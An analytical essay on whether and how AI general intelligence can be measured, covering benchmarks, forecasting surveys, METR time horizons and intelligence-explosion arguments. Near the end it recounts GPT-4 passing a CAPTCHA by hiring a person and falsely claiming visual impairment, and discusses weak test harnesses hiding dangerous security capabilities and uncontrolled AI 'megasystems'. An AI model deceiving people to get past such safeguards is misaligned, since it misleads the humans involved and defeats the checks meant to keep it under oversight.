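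GDPx tests AI models in chip design, law, biology and eight other fields. The best model scored only 12 per cent in early November, but this doesn't show that AI is below the human level at such work. Kan and colleagues designed the test to be hard for the strongest models, and no single person is an expert in all 11 fields. A specialist would presumably beat the models in some fields, while an ordinary person might score close to zero. GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken a substantial lead on GDPx, according to thezvi.

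There is less evidence about AI's ability to do open-ended research, where part of the work is choosing a good question. FrontierMath problems provide little evidence of this ability because someone else has already chosen the question. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score on TasteVal, a test meant to measure taste in research, but thezvi suspects that the test measures skill at designing experiments instead, and that some of the answers may have leaked.

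Robotics results vary widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41 per cent on Ember-0, up from the previous record of 20 per cent. Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with 96 per cent success. Engineers can prepare a robot for a fixed job in a factory, but people also cope with kitchens and building sites that nobody has prepared for them. Neither report includes human results, so we can't tell from the scores how far these systems are from human level.

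Models have also had trouble labeling pictures. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* described a test in which the statistician Gary Smith asked models to draw a possum and label parts of its body. They drew good possums but placed the labels almost at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. The commenter blamed the models' lack of experience of the world outside text. Another commenter replied that developers had probably trained the vision and language parts separately and joined them later, and predicted that models would pass the test within one to three years.

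Other visual skills have improved quickly since. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.19 out of 1 on a test of reading sheet music, while Astra scored 0.84. On a test of finding items on a computer screen, the score rose from 76.9 to 92.7 per cent. These gains fit the engineering explanation better than the idea that models can't connect words to what they see, though neither test involves drawing.

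### Whether AI is becoming less uneven

The ARC tests exposed weaknesses in AI that developers then reduced. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private tasks in the first version, and at least two ordinary members of the public solved every task in the second. GPT-6.2 Astra now scores 98.5 per cent on the first version and 95.8 per cent on the second, on which two versions of GPT-5 scored only about 10 and 18 per cent.

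When the third version came out in March 2026, no leading model reached 1 per cent. The best score is now 70.3 or 100 per cent, depending on the harness.

This could mean that AI's weak spots are disappearing, that they are improving more slowly than its strengths, or that the tests no longer reveal them. The next table uses invented numbers. In it, a person scores 100 at both skills, and the old test of games has a maximum score of 100.

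| | Maths | New games | Score on the old games test |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 300 | 50 | 50 |
| The weak spot vanishes | 400 | 150 | 100 |
| The weak spot improves slowly | 900 | 75 | 75 |
| The test stops finding it | 900 | 50 | 100 |

If the AI improves at games, its weak spot, but improves faster at maths, its abilities become more uneven. In this case, its maths score goes from 6 times its games score to 12 times. The old test gives the same result whether the weakness has gone or the AI has only learned to do well on that test.

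A new test of the same skill would show whether a weakness had been removed or only hidden. The Decoder describes an example in which a harness had only hidden it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on one ARC-AGI-3 game using a harness that people had built for it, and zero on an unfamiliar game.

OpenAI found a less extreme case in computer security. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that models might have seen those flaws before, so it made a second test using flaws from the previous three months. Astra's score fell to 39 per cent, and Sol's fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. Familiarity may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may be harder to exploit, but Astra clearly hadn't mastered the skill despite its perfect score on the first test.

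Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores are more convincing because they come from games that ARC Prize hasn't released. Developers could still have trained the model on similar games. ARC Prize says the games are limited, with fixed rules and definite goals, so success at them may not carry over to messier situations.

It is harder to tell whether AI's weak skills are catching up with its strong ones, because some of its scores are already near the maximum. Astra can gain only 2.4 more points on FrontierMath Tier 4, however much better it gets at mathematics. If its weaker scores keep rising, its scores will become more even whether or not its abilities do. We would need measures without a ceiling for both the strong and the weak skills, such as how many actions a player takes or how rare a performance is among people.

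Researchers could also measure how long testers take to find something that most people can do and the best AI can't. The search should take longer with each generation of models if these weak spots are vanishing, but determined testers should still find new ones quickly if the old tests have merely stopped revealing them. ARC Prize is now considering tests of self-improvement and open-ended innovation, which most people don't find easy. This may mean that puzzles easy for people but hard for AI are running out, or it may just reflect what researchers now find interesting.

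Weaknesses can also come back. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants, a failing he thought developers had fixed. The company Every, which tries out new models on its own work, called it a step back for writing. One user disagreed, saying it wrote much more clearly than the leading Claude models. Although these are only impressions, they are a reason not to assume a weakness has gone for good once a new model does well.

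I think AI's weakness at simple games has mostly gone, apart from the trouble with notes, and its physical work is improving from a low base. This counts against the prediction that people will keep lasting advantages, at least for short puzzles. It doesn't count against the prediction that AI will skip a humanlike phase, because Sol was already solving research problems while it was hopeless at the games, and by the time Astra had overtaken people at the games, it had moved further ahead at mathematics.

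### What a bizarre error shows

People were arguing about AI's strange mistakes long before chatbots. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recount that in 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues described how to alter an image so slightly that people can't see the difference, but an image classifier (a program that labels pictures) mislabels it. Researchers call these altered images adversarial examples.

Many took adversarial examples as proof that classifiers didn't understand what they were labelling. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in 2015 that classifiers had built a "Potemkin village", which looks fine on ordinary pictures but proves fake when tested with unusual ones. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also used adversarial examples to argue that deep learning was superficial.

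In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues concluded instead that classifiers were responding consistently to features that really were in the images but that people couldn't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel take this to show that the classifiers were responding reasonably, in an alien way.

I think this explains the mistakes but doesn't fully excuse them. A self-driving car has to read a road sign as human drivers do, so a real pattern that people can't see is still dangerous if it makes the car misread the sign. But the explanation is evidence against the claim that the classifiers had learned nothing.

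Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle shows that a program has a blind spot, not that its general intelligence is low. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody thinks these make us unintelligent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that critics who dismiss AI over one absurd mistake are assuming a single intelligence scale, on which such a mistake would put the system far below us.

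Their conclusion is right, but it doesn't depend on rejecting a single scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index is such a scale, and its formula predicts that GPT-5 would fail 4 per cent of the time on a benchmark far below the model's level (with a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 2). People often fail at easy things too, so one such error isn't decisive.

Under Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition of general intelligence, errors count against a system when they stop it from achieving many of its goals, regardless of how bizarre the errors look.

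Suppose a job takes 100 steps, a model gets each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the job. If the mistakes are independent, the model finishes 37 per cent of jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it corrects nine out of ten mistakes, it finishes about 90 per cent.

The structure of the job matters as well. A robot that sorts parts correctly 96 per cent of the time does 96 per cent of the sorting, because a mistake with one part doesn't affect the next. If it had to assemble something in 25 steps, with the same success rate at each, it would succeed only 36 per cent of the time, because every step has to go right.

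A tester should find out how often errors occur in normal use, how many kinds of task they affect, and whether the system notices them. An adversarial image found by a long search may almost never occur by chance, though it still matters where an opponent has a reason to look for one. A tendency to misunderstand what people want is much worse, because it can spoil almost any task. A system with that one fault could have less general intelligence than a system with a dozen strange blind spots.

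### The claim that AI has already reached human level

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that current language models have human-level intelligence. They meant that the models meet a standard of broad competence, not that they have the same strengths and weaknesses as humans.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes a standard for general intelligence whose starting point is a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Johnson, in an article for the University of California, explains that the standard calls for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for strong performance within each. It doesn't require perfection, a human way of thinking or mastery of everything, since no person masters everything.

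Chen and his co-authors sort the evidence into three tiers and say that the best models have reached the first two. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test reported in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The middle tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people ever achieve.

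Chen and his co-authors are closer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view than they seem. They describe AI as an "alien" intelligence and admit that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary. If they are right, AI has met one standard of human-level intelligence without resembling people.

They also argue that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than we now have for AI. That is true, but we can infer a lot about a person from a little evidence, because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can hold a conversation can almost certainly learn a simple game too. Sol, however, could do advanced mathematics but not the games, at least in the official harness.

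The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in the comments on Daily Nous that we infer intelligence from behaviour because intelligence is the best explanation of it, so what produced the behaviour is relevant. His example was an enormous look-up table that lists a good reply to everything anyone could type. The table would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

The table does show that intelligence can't be defined as giving good answers. It is less useful for judging real systems, since no one could build a table that size. Maudlin replies that an unintelligent system can be much smaller and cites language models as proof, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

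Another commenter, Daniel Story, thought Chen and his co-authors shifted their standard. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but when critics say this includes controlling a body, Chen and his co-authors call the requirement anthropocentric. They point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence. Story's objection seems fair to me. Leaving out physical skills is reasonable, but it is still a choice about which tasks to count, and it excludes some of the tasks at which people most clearly outperform AI.

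Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object that good benchmark results don't show robustness, meaning reliable performance when conditions change. They accuse Chen and his co-authors of weakening the original idea of AGI. Their best evidence is a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often matched, but people held back when the evidence was thin while the models stayed confident, a difference that the ratings alone would not have shown.

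Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years, but that figure also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI. They say that AI's solutions to open mathematical problems mostly recombine known techniques, a claim that may be harder to defend after the results on prime numbers. The formal definition of intelligence they appeal to is Legg and Hutter's, which ranks agents differently depending on the choice of universal machine.

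Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that we have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, because engineers built them to predict the next token. We have no such explanation of human thought, he says, so we have to credit people with intelligence. He would therefore accept as evidence of general intelligence in AI only behaviour that its known mechanism can't fully explain. But an explanation of how a system works can also explain how it manages to be intelligent. A complete account of how neurons work, for example, wouldn't show that people had never been intelligent.

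Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Better test results won't persuade someone who rejects functionalism. *Turing cycles* (2026) finds fault with the question itself, because Chen and his co-authors switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two meant the same thing.

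A commenter on Leiter Reports asked what exactly is supposed to be intelligent. The commenter argued that "an LLM" isn't a natural unit like a person or a dog, and that we decide whether to count two versions of GPT, or two conversations with the same version, as one thing or two. This goes too far if it means that we can't test AI at all. But ARC Prize faced a practical version of the problem, because Astra's score depended so much on its memory features. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run code, and it built a maze solver and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help.

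## What forecasts can predict without a single scale

People can forecast AI without a single scale of intelligence if they name an event that others would recognize when it happened. In the invented example of memory, reasoning and planning, two ordinary averages gave dates for parity with humans that were more than a year and a half apart. Real forecasts of human-level AI differ by decades, only partly because their definitions differ.

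### Two questions about every human job

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and it asks them about two events that sound nearly identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) gives the wording from the 2023 survey. High-level machine intelligence arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that for each one, "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". In both questions, AI Impacts tells respondents to ignore the advantages of being human, such as being acceptable on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

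In every survey, researchers have put the full automation of jobs more than fifty years after machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yet jobs consist of tasks, so the two events should come at about the same time. Researchers gave each event a 50 per cent chance of happening by the date shown below.

| Answers from | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap in years |
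|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The last row comes from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that edition of its survey in September 2026, when even its newest figures were almost two years old. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts samples from.

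Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions besides the definitions. Only the first question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before giving a date for full automation, people had to think about four specific jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of such a job may well give a later date.

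Neither definition requires weights, because machines have to be better at everything. Avoiding a composite score therefore doesn't make people's forecasts consistent.

Forecasts also vary with the form of the question, even when the event stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked some people by what year there would be a 50 per cent chance that high-level machine intelligence had arrived, and asked others how likely it was to arrive by certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain the gap.

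They also asked people how much progress their own field had made since they joined it, as a fraction of the progress needed to reach human level. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years. Like the phrase "halfway to AGI", this method assumes that progress can be measured as an amount.

Definitions can also change when others repeat them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the gap of about 69 years, but describes high-level machine intelligence as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. A reader who relied on this description would think the researchers expected the easier event in 2047.

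### Different events and different people

The forecasting website Metaculus uses checklists to avoid vague definitions. To count as "weakly general" AI in one of its questions, a single system must pass a text-based Turing test, interpret ambiguous sentences, do well on the math section of an American college admissions exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. To count as the first general AI in another, a system must pass a harder, two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on exams in many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car from its instructions.

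Forecasters have generally expected the second event several years after the first, which is reasonable because only the second checklist requires a robot. But a system has to pass every item on a checklist, so its worst skill determines the result. If AI could do everything on the second list except build the car, the question would stay open, however good AI had become at other tasks. Someone also has to run all the tests on one system, and a company with a useful product may have no reason to test it on Montezuma's Revenge.

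The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

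The 2050 date is easy to misread because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. An expert who gave an 80 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, and an even chance that it would come by 2050 if it came by then, would give only a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050. The date by which that expert thought AGI more likely than not to arrive would be later than 2050.

The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which should make the event easier to achieve than high-level machine intelligence. Yet its experts gave a later date than the AI Impacts respondents, who had answered over a year earlier. The 90th-percentile standard may explain some of the gap, but the two surveys also differed in their respondents and wording. The published dates don't show how much each difference contributed.

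A difference of opinion is easier to identify when two groups answer the same question. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked American adults and Anthropic staff whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 39 per cent of the public expected this, compared with 91 per cent of the staff. Another of their comparisons is harder to interpret. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their own work by 2030, compared with 5 per cent of American workers. The questions were worded similarly, but the staff mostly do research, software and office work, while American workers also include nurses and roofers.

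People can interpret the same definition of AGI differently. A Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026 defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), about 22 per cent said it already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years, and 4 per cent thought it was impossible. They had all seen the same AI systems, so those who said AGI existed and those who expected it soon may have agreed about what the systems could do but disagreed about how wide a "wide range" has to be.

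### Hours of human work

METR's time horizon replaces the comparison with a whole person by a comparison with a person's working time. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then has each AI model attempt the same tasks. Models usually succeed less often at tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to the results, which we can write as

*p*(*t*) = σ(*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)),

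where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *β* is how steeply that chance falls, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The time horizon is *h*, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and *β* is 0.6. The formula gives it a 35 per cent chance of completing a ten-hour task and an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task. At a required success rate of 80 per cent, its horizon is therefore one hour rather than five. The hours measure how long a person would take, so the model itself may finish in minutes.

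Hours form a ratio scale, so one horizon can be twice as long as another, but that doesn't mean the model with the longer horizon is twice as intelligent. The model in the earlier example, which got each step wrong 1 per cent of the time, has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If its accuracy on each step rises from 99 to only 99.5 per cent, its horizon doubles to 138 steps.

The measure also depends on who is timed. METR found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a piece of software as the people who maintained it. A model with a horizon of ten hours based on contractors' times might have a horizon of two hours or less based on maintainers' times.

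There is no single horizon for all work, either. METR compared several fields in 2025 and found horizons of roughly one to several hours for software, competition mathematics and science questions. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a 100-minute horizon in software might have had a horizon of only one or two minutes for screen use. Horizons were growing quickly in both fields, but more slowly in self-driving cars. An overall horizon would require weighting the different fields, which is the problem the measure seemed to avoid.

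In software, the test tasks are now too easy for the models. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, the task length at which it would succeed half the time is longer than any task in the collection, and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve relating success to task length. METR now calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks would help, but someone would have to time skilled people on work that takes days or weeks, and such work rarely has a clear right answer that a computer can check.

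Forecasters can still use the horizon within its range. They can reasonably predict when AI will complete half of a given set of one-day programming tasks, and easily check the result. Predicting from this when AI could run a company or do a year of scientific research requires further assumptions about how one kind of work resembles another.

### The share of tasks that AI can do

Forecasts can also measure how much human work AI could take over. In a 2023 model of AI progress, the researcher Tom Davidson defined the length of a "takeoff" as the time between AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could do all of them. "Readily" means a company could profitably switch to AI after less than a year of engineering and reorganization. Davidson's central estimate for the length of the takeoff was about three years.

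Davidson needs weights for the starting point but not the endpoint, and he takes them from the economic value of the tasks. This is sensible for studying economic growth, though it leaves out unpaid work, as OpenAI's definition of AGI does. Prices also change. If AI makes translation almost free, translation becomes a smaller part of the economy, so its weight depends on whether one uses prices from before or after AI learned to translate.

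The share of tasks that AI can do also differs from its effect on output. Davidson's model combines tasks using a formula from the same family as the averages *M*ₚ in the discussion of overall parity, with *p* below zero, so the tasks AI can't do limit how much the others add to output. AI that could do 80 per cent of the work might therefore have much less than 80 per cent of the effect of AI that could do all of it.

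*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) illustrates the choices behind a count of tasks. It starts with the 18,786 tasks in O*NET, an American database of what people do in their jobs. The researchers had GPT-4 pick out those on which a language model could save at least 10 per cent of a worker's time, which left 11,768, or about 63 per cent. They note that some earlier work used a cut-off of 50 per cent, which would have left fewer.

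If AI could do half of the 11,768 tasks suitable for language models and none of the others, it could do 50 per cent of the suitable tasks but 31 per cent of all tasks. Both figures would be correct, but a forecast that AI would pass 40 per cent would be right on the first measure and wrong on the second. Any count that weights tasks equally also depends on how O*NET divides work into tasks.

The share of tasks AI can do is still useful for tracking change if the list and the cut-off stay the same. If that share rises from 30 to 50 per cent, AI has improved at the listed tasks, even if the list is arbitrary. We can't infer from this how far AI is from human level, because the remaining half may be much harder.

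### Named milestones

Forecasters can also pick one capability that they think matters and predict when AI will have it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this for a series of milestones. The first is the automated coder, an AI that can fully automate coding. AI meets this standard if the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than lose AI for coding. The model then covers the automation of "research taste", or judgement about which experiments are worth running, and ends with superintelligence.

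The test for an automated coder depends on how much a weakness in one part of programming, such as reading old code, finding faults or guessing what a customer wants, would matter to an employer. The employer has better reasons for its decision than someone judging intelligence in general, because it knows what it needs the code for. But no employer is likely to have to decide this, so forecasters will have to guess what it would do.

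The last milestone, AI that is "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks", allows exceptions, as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence does. It also needs a threshold for "much better".

A fixed definition also makes changes in a forecast easier to follow. In December 2025 the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous one, largely because the new model assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites an update from November 2026 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". When the milestones stay the same, shifts like these reflect new evidence or new assumptions about progress.

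A forecast that combines several milestones is harder to check. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities. Economists gave a 47 per cent chance of "moderate" progress by 2030, in which AI runs semi-autonomous research laboratories, writes high-quality novels and completes complex projects with oversight. They gave a 14 per cent chance of "rapid" progress, in which AI does years of research in days, produces prize-winning books and music, and can act as independently as a chief executive.

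These scenarios assume that the feats will arrive at about the same time. A system that did years of research in days but wrote dull novels would fit neither description properly. The evidence on AI's uneven abilities suggests that such a system is quite likely. Separate forecasts for each feat would be less vivid, but they would still hold up if the feats arrived in an unexpected order.

### An intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence

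Much of the interest in human-level AI comes from the idea that it would start an intelligence explosion. I think Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that without a linear order of minds, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". But the explosion is supposed to come from a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, and that loop might work even if minds have no such order.

In his 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers first stated the argument in terms of intelligence. The argument was that there will be human-level AI, which will lead to AI more intelligent than any person, which will lead to superintelligence. He described superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument relies on the premise that any gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent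 systems. Both the mouse comparison and the word "proportionate" imply that intelligence comes in amounts.

Chalmers saw that some readers would reject this, so he gave a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes only that some capacity, *G*, amplifies itself and that *G* correlates loosely with another capacity we care about, *H*. *G* amplifies itself if a system with more *G* can create systems with proportionately more *G* again. If nothing gets in the way, *G* will keep growing and *H* will grow with it.

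*G* still needs units, but it can be much narrower than intelligence. The speed of AI research is a good candidate because we already know how to measure time. If a team used to need ten months for a project and now needs two, we can say it works five times as fast without saying how intelligent its AI is.

To see when the loop would produce an explosion, suppose that researchers measure progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard, and count each halving as one step. The first step takes six months, and every step makes research 50 per cent faster. But the easy ideas run out, so every step also takes more work than the last. If research speed grows by a factor of *m* at each step and the work by a factor of *d*, each step takes *d*/*m* times as long as the one before.

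| Step | Months, if each step takes 20% more work | Months, if each step takes 80% more work |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| Third | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Fourth | 3.1 | 10.4 |

In the middle column, *d*/*m* is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8, and progress keeps accelerating. All the later steps would fit within 30 months of the start if nothing stopped them, though something would, such as a physical limit or the time needed to train a system. In the last column, *d*/*m* is 1.2 and progress slows down, even though AI makes research faster at every step. So an explosion depends on how *m* compares with *d*, and a ranking of minds wouldn't help predict one.

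Measuring research speed also involves hidden choices. If coding takes up 40 per cent of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project takes 64 per cent as long as before, so research is only about 1.6 times faster. A company could truthfully report either number. Different projects also speed up by different amounts. Suppose two projects used to take ten months each, and AI cuts the first to one month but doesn't change the second. The average of the two speed-ups is 5.5, but the total work falls from 20 months to 11, which is a speed-up of only about 1.8.

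Here, though, the second calculation is better because the company has to do both projects, so its workload determines the weights. Intelligence in general has no comparable workload to determine them. The standard for the trained system is more arbitrary. Researchers may halve the computing needed for good results in mathematics but not in robotics, so the number of steps they have taken can depend on the test.

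Measuring the speed in practice is difficult too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests, among other measures, asking the staff of AI companies how much faster they work with AI, how many hours it saves them and how far it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Such surveys are easy to run, but people can be badly wrong about their own speed. In a METR trial of early-2025 AI tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Timing comparable projects with and without AI would be more reliable, but few companies would want to give up AI on half of their projects.

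If research accelerates, the effect on other abilities depends on the correlation between Chalmers's *G* and *H*. Abilities have risen together in language models so far, but perhaps only because developers have worked on all of them. If so, faster research could produce AI that was extraordinarily good at AI research but ordinary at other tasks, such as negotiating or running a hospital. Its developers could then direct that research at those weaknesses. Progress would probably be faster where a computer can generate practice problems and check the answers than where learning requires patients, factories or years of waiting.

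The explosion therefore doesn't need a single scale to begin, or human-level AI in any general sense. Some researchers already seem to think so. In the Cybernews poll, 27 of the 103 respondents (26.2 per cent) said that AI could already improve itself recursively, by helping to create a better version that could continue the process with little human help. Only 23 (22.3 per cent) said that AGI existed, so at least four must have believed in self-improvement without AGI. The sample is tiny, but their position makes sense.

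AI Impacts, by contrast, asks about an intelligence explosion after high-level machine intelligence. In 2023, the median respondent gave roughly even odds that the argument for such an explosion, in which technological progress becomes over ten times faster within five years, was broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10 per cent two years after high-level machine intelligence, and 60 per cent after thirty. If research could accelerate before machines can do every task, the period these questions cover starts too late.

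People who agree that the loop is possible can still disagree about what it would do. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about when it would happen, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This looks like a disagreement about the world, perhaps about something like *m* and *d*, that better definitions won't remove.

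### Waiting for a humanlike machine

Schneider warns that people who wait for strict AGI may overlook today's chatbots and the larger systems that developers build by connecting them. One of her examples is GPT-4, which got past a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs) by hiring a person to solve it and claiming to be visually impaired. The model lacked a skill that nearly everyone has and used persuasion instead. Millwood describes this kind of substitution, and someone waiting for AI to see as well as people do would have had no reason to expect it.

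Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly conclude that people with too narrow an idea of intelligence may fail to recognize a highly intelligent system that thinks in unfamiliar ways.

Demanding definitions make the problem worse. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argued that AI could kill everyone before high-level machine intelligence or full automation arrived, and that progress towards either is a poor guide to how close such a disaster is. The argument is sound even if one thinks the disaster unlikely, because a system needs only the abilities that a particular disaster requires. Those may not include folding laundry or doing surgery more cheaply than a person.

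A defender of current practice can reply that AI companies already prepare for specific dangers without waiting for a humanlike machine. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets separate thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, computer security and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the highest level in computer security if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. It could do this while failing every simple game in ARC-AGI-3, and OpenAI would still have to respond.

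A model can meet the top threshold for self-improvement by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. Applying this measure of research speed requires someone to judge what counts as a generation, but not whether the model is as intelligent as a person.

I think this reply answers most of Schneider's warning where such thresholds exist. The warning still applies to governments and members of the public who wait for AGI to arrive before taking notice. It also applies to dangers that nobody has set a threshold for. Testing an AI against a threshold for computer security will not reveal an unusual talent for manipulating people, and if AI's abilities are as strange as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, some of the dangerous ones may be hard to think of in advance.

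Tests can also miss a capability that is on the list. Astra's score on the ARC games depended heavily on the harness. If testers used a weak harness in a security test, they might conclude that a model was below a threshold that it could exceed when a user ran it with better software.

Tests of one model at a time also don't cover what Schneider calls the AI megasystem problem. She worries that AI services from different companies, none of them dangerous alone, could interact and form a larger system that no company designed or controls. Each service might stay below every threshold while the combination exceeded one, and it isn't clear which company would be responsible for testing the combination.
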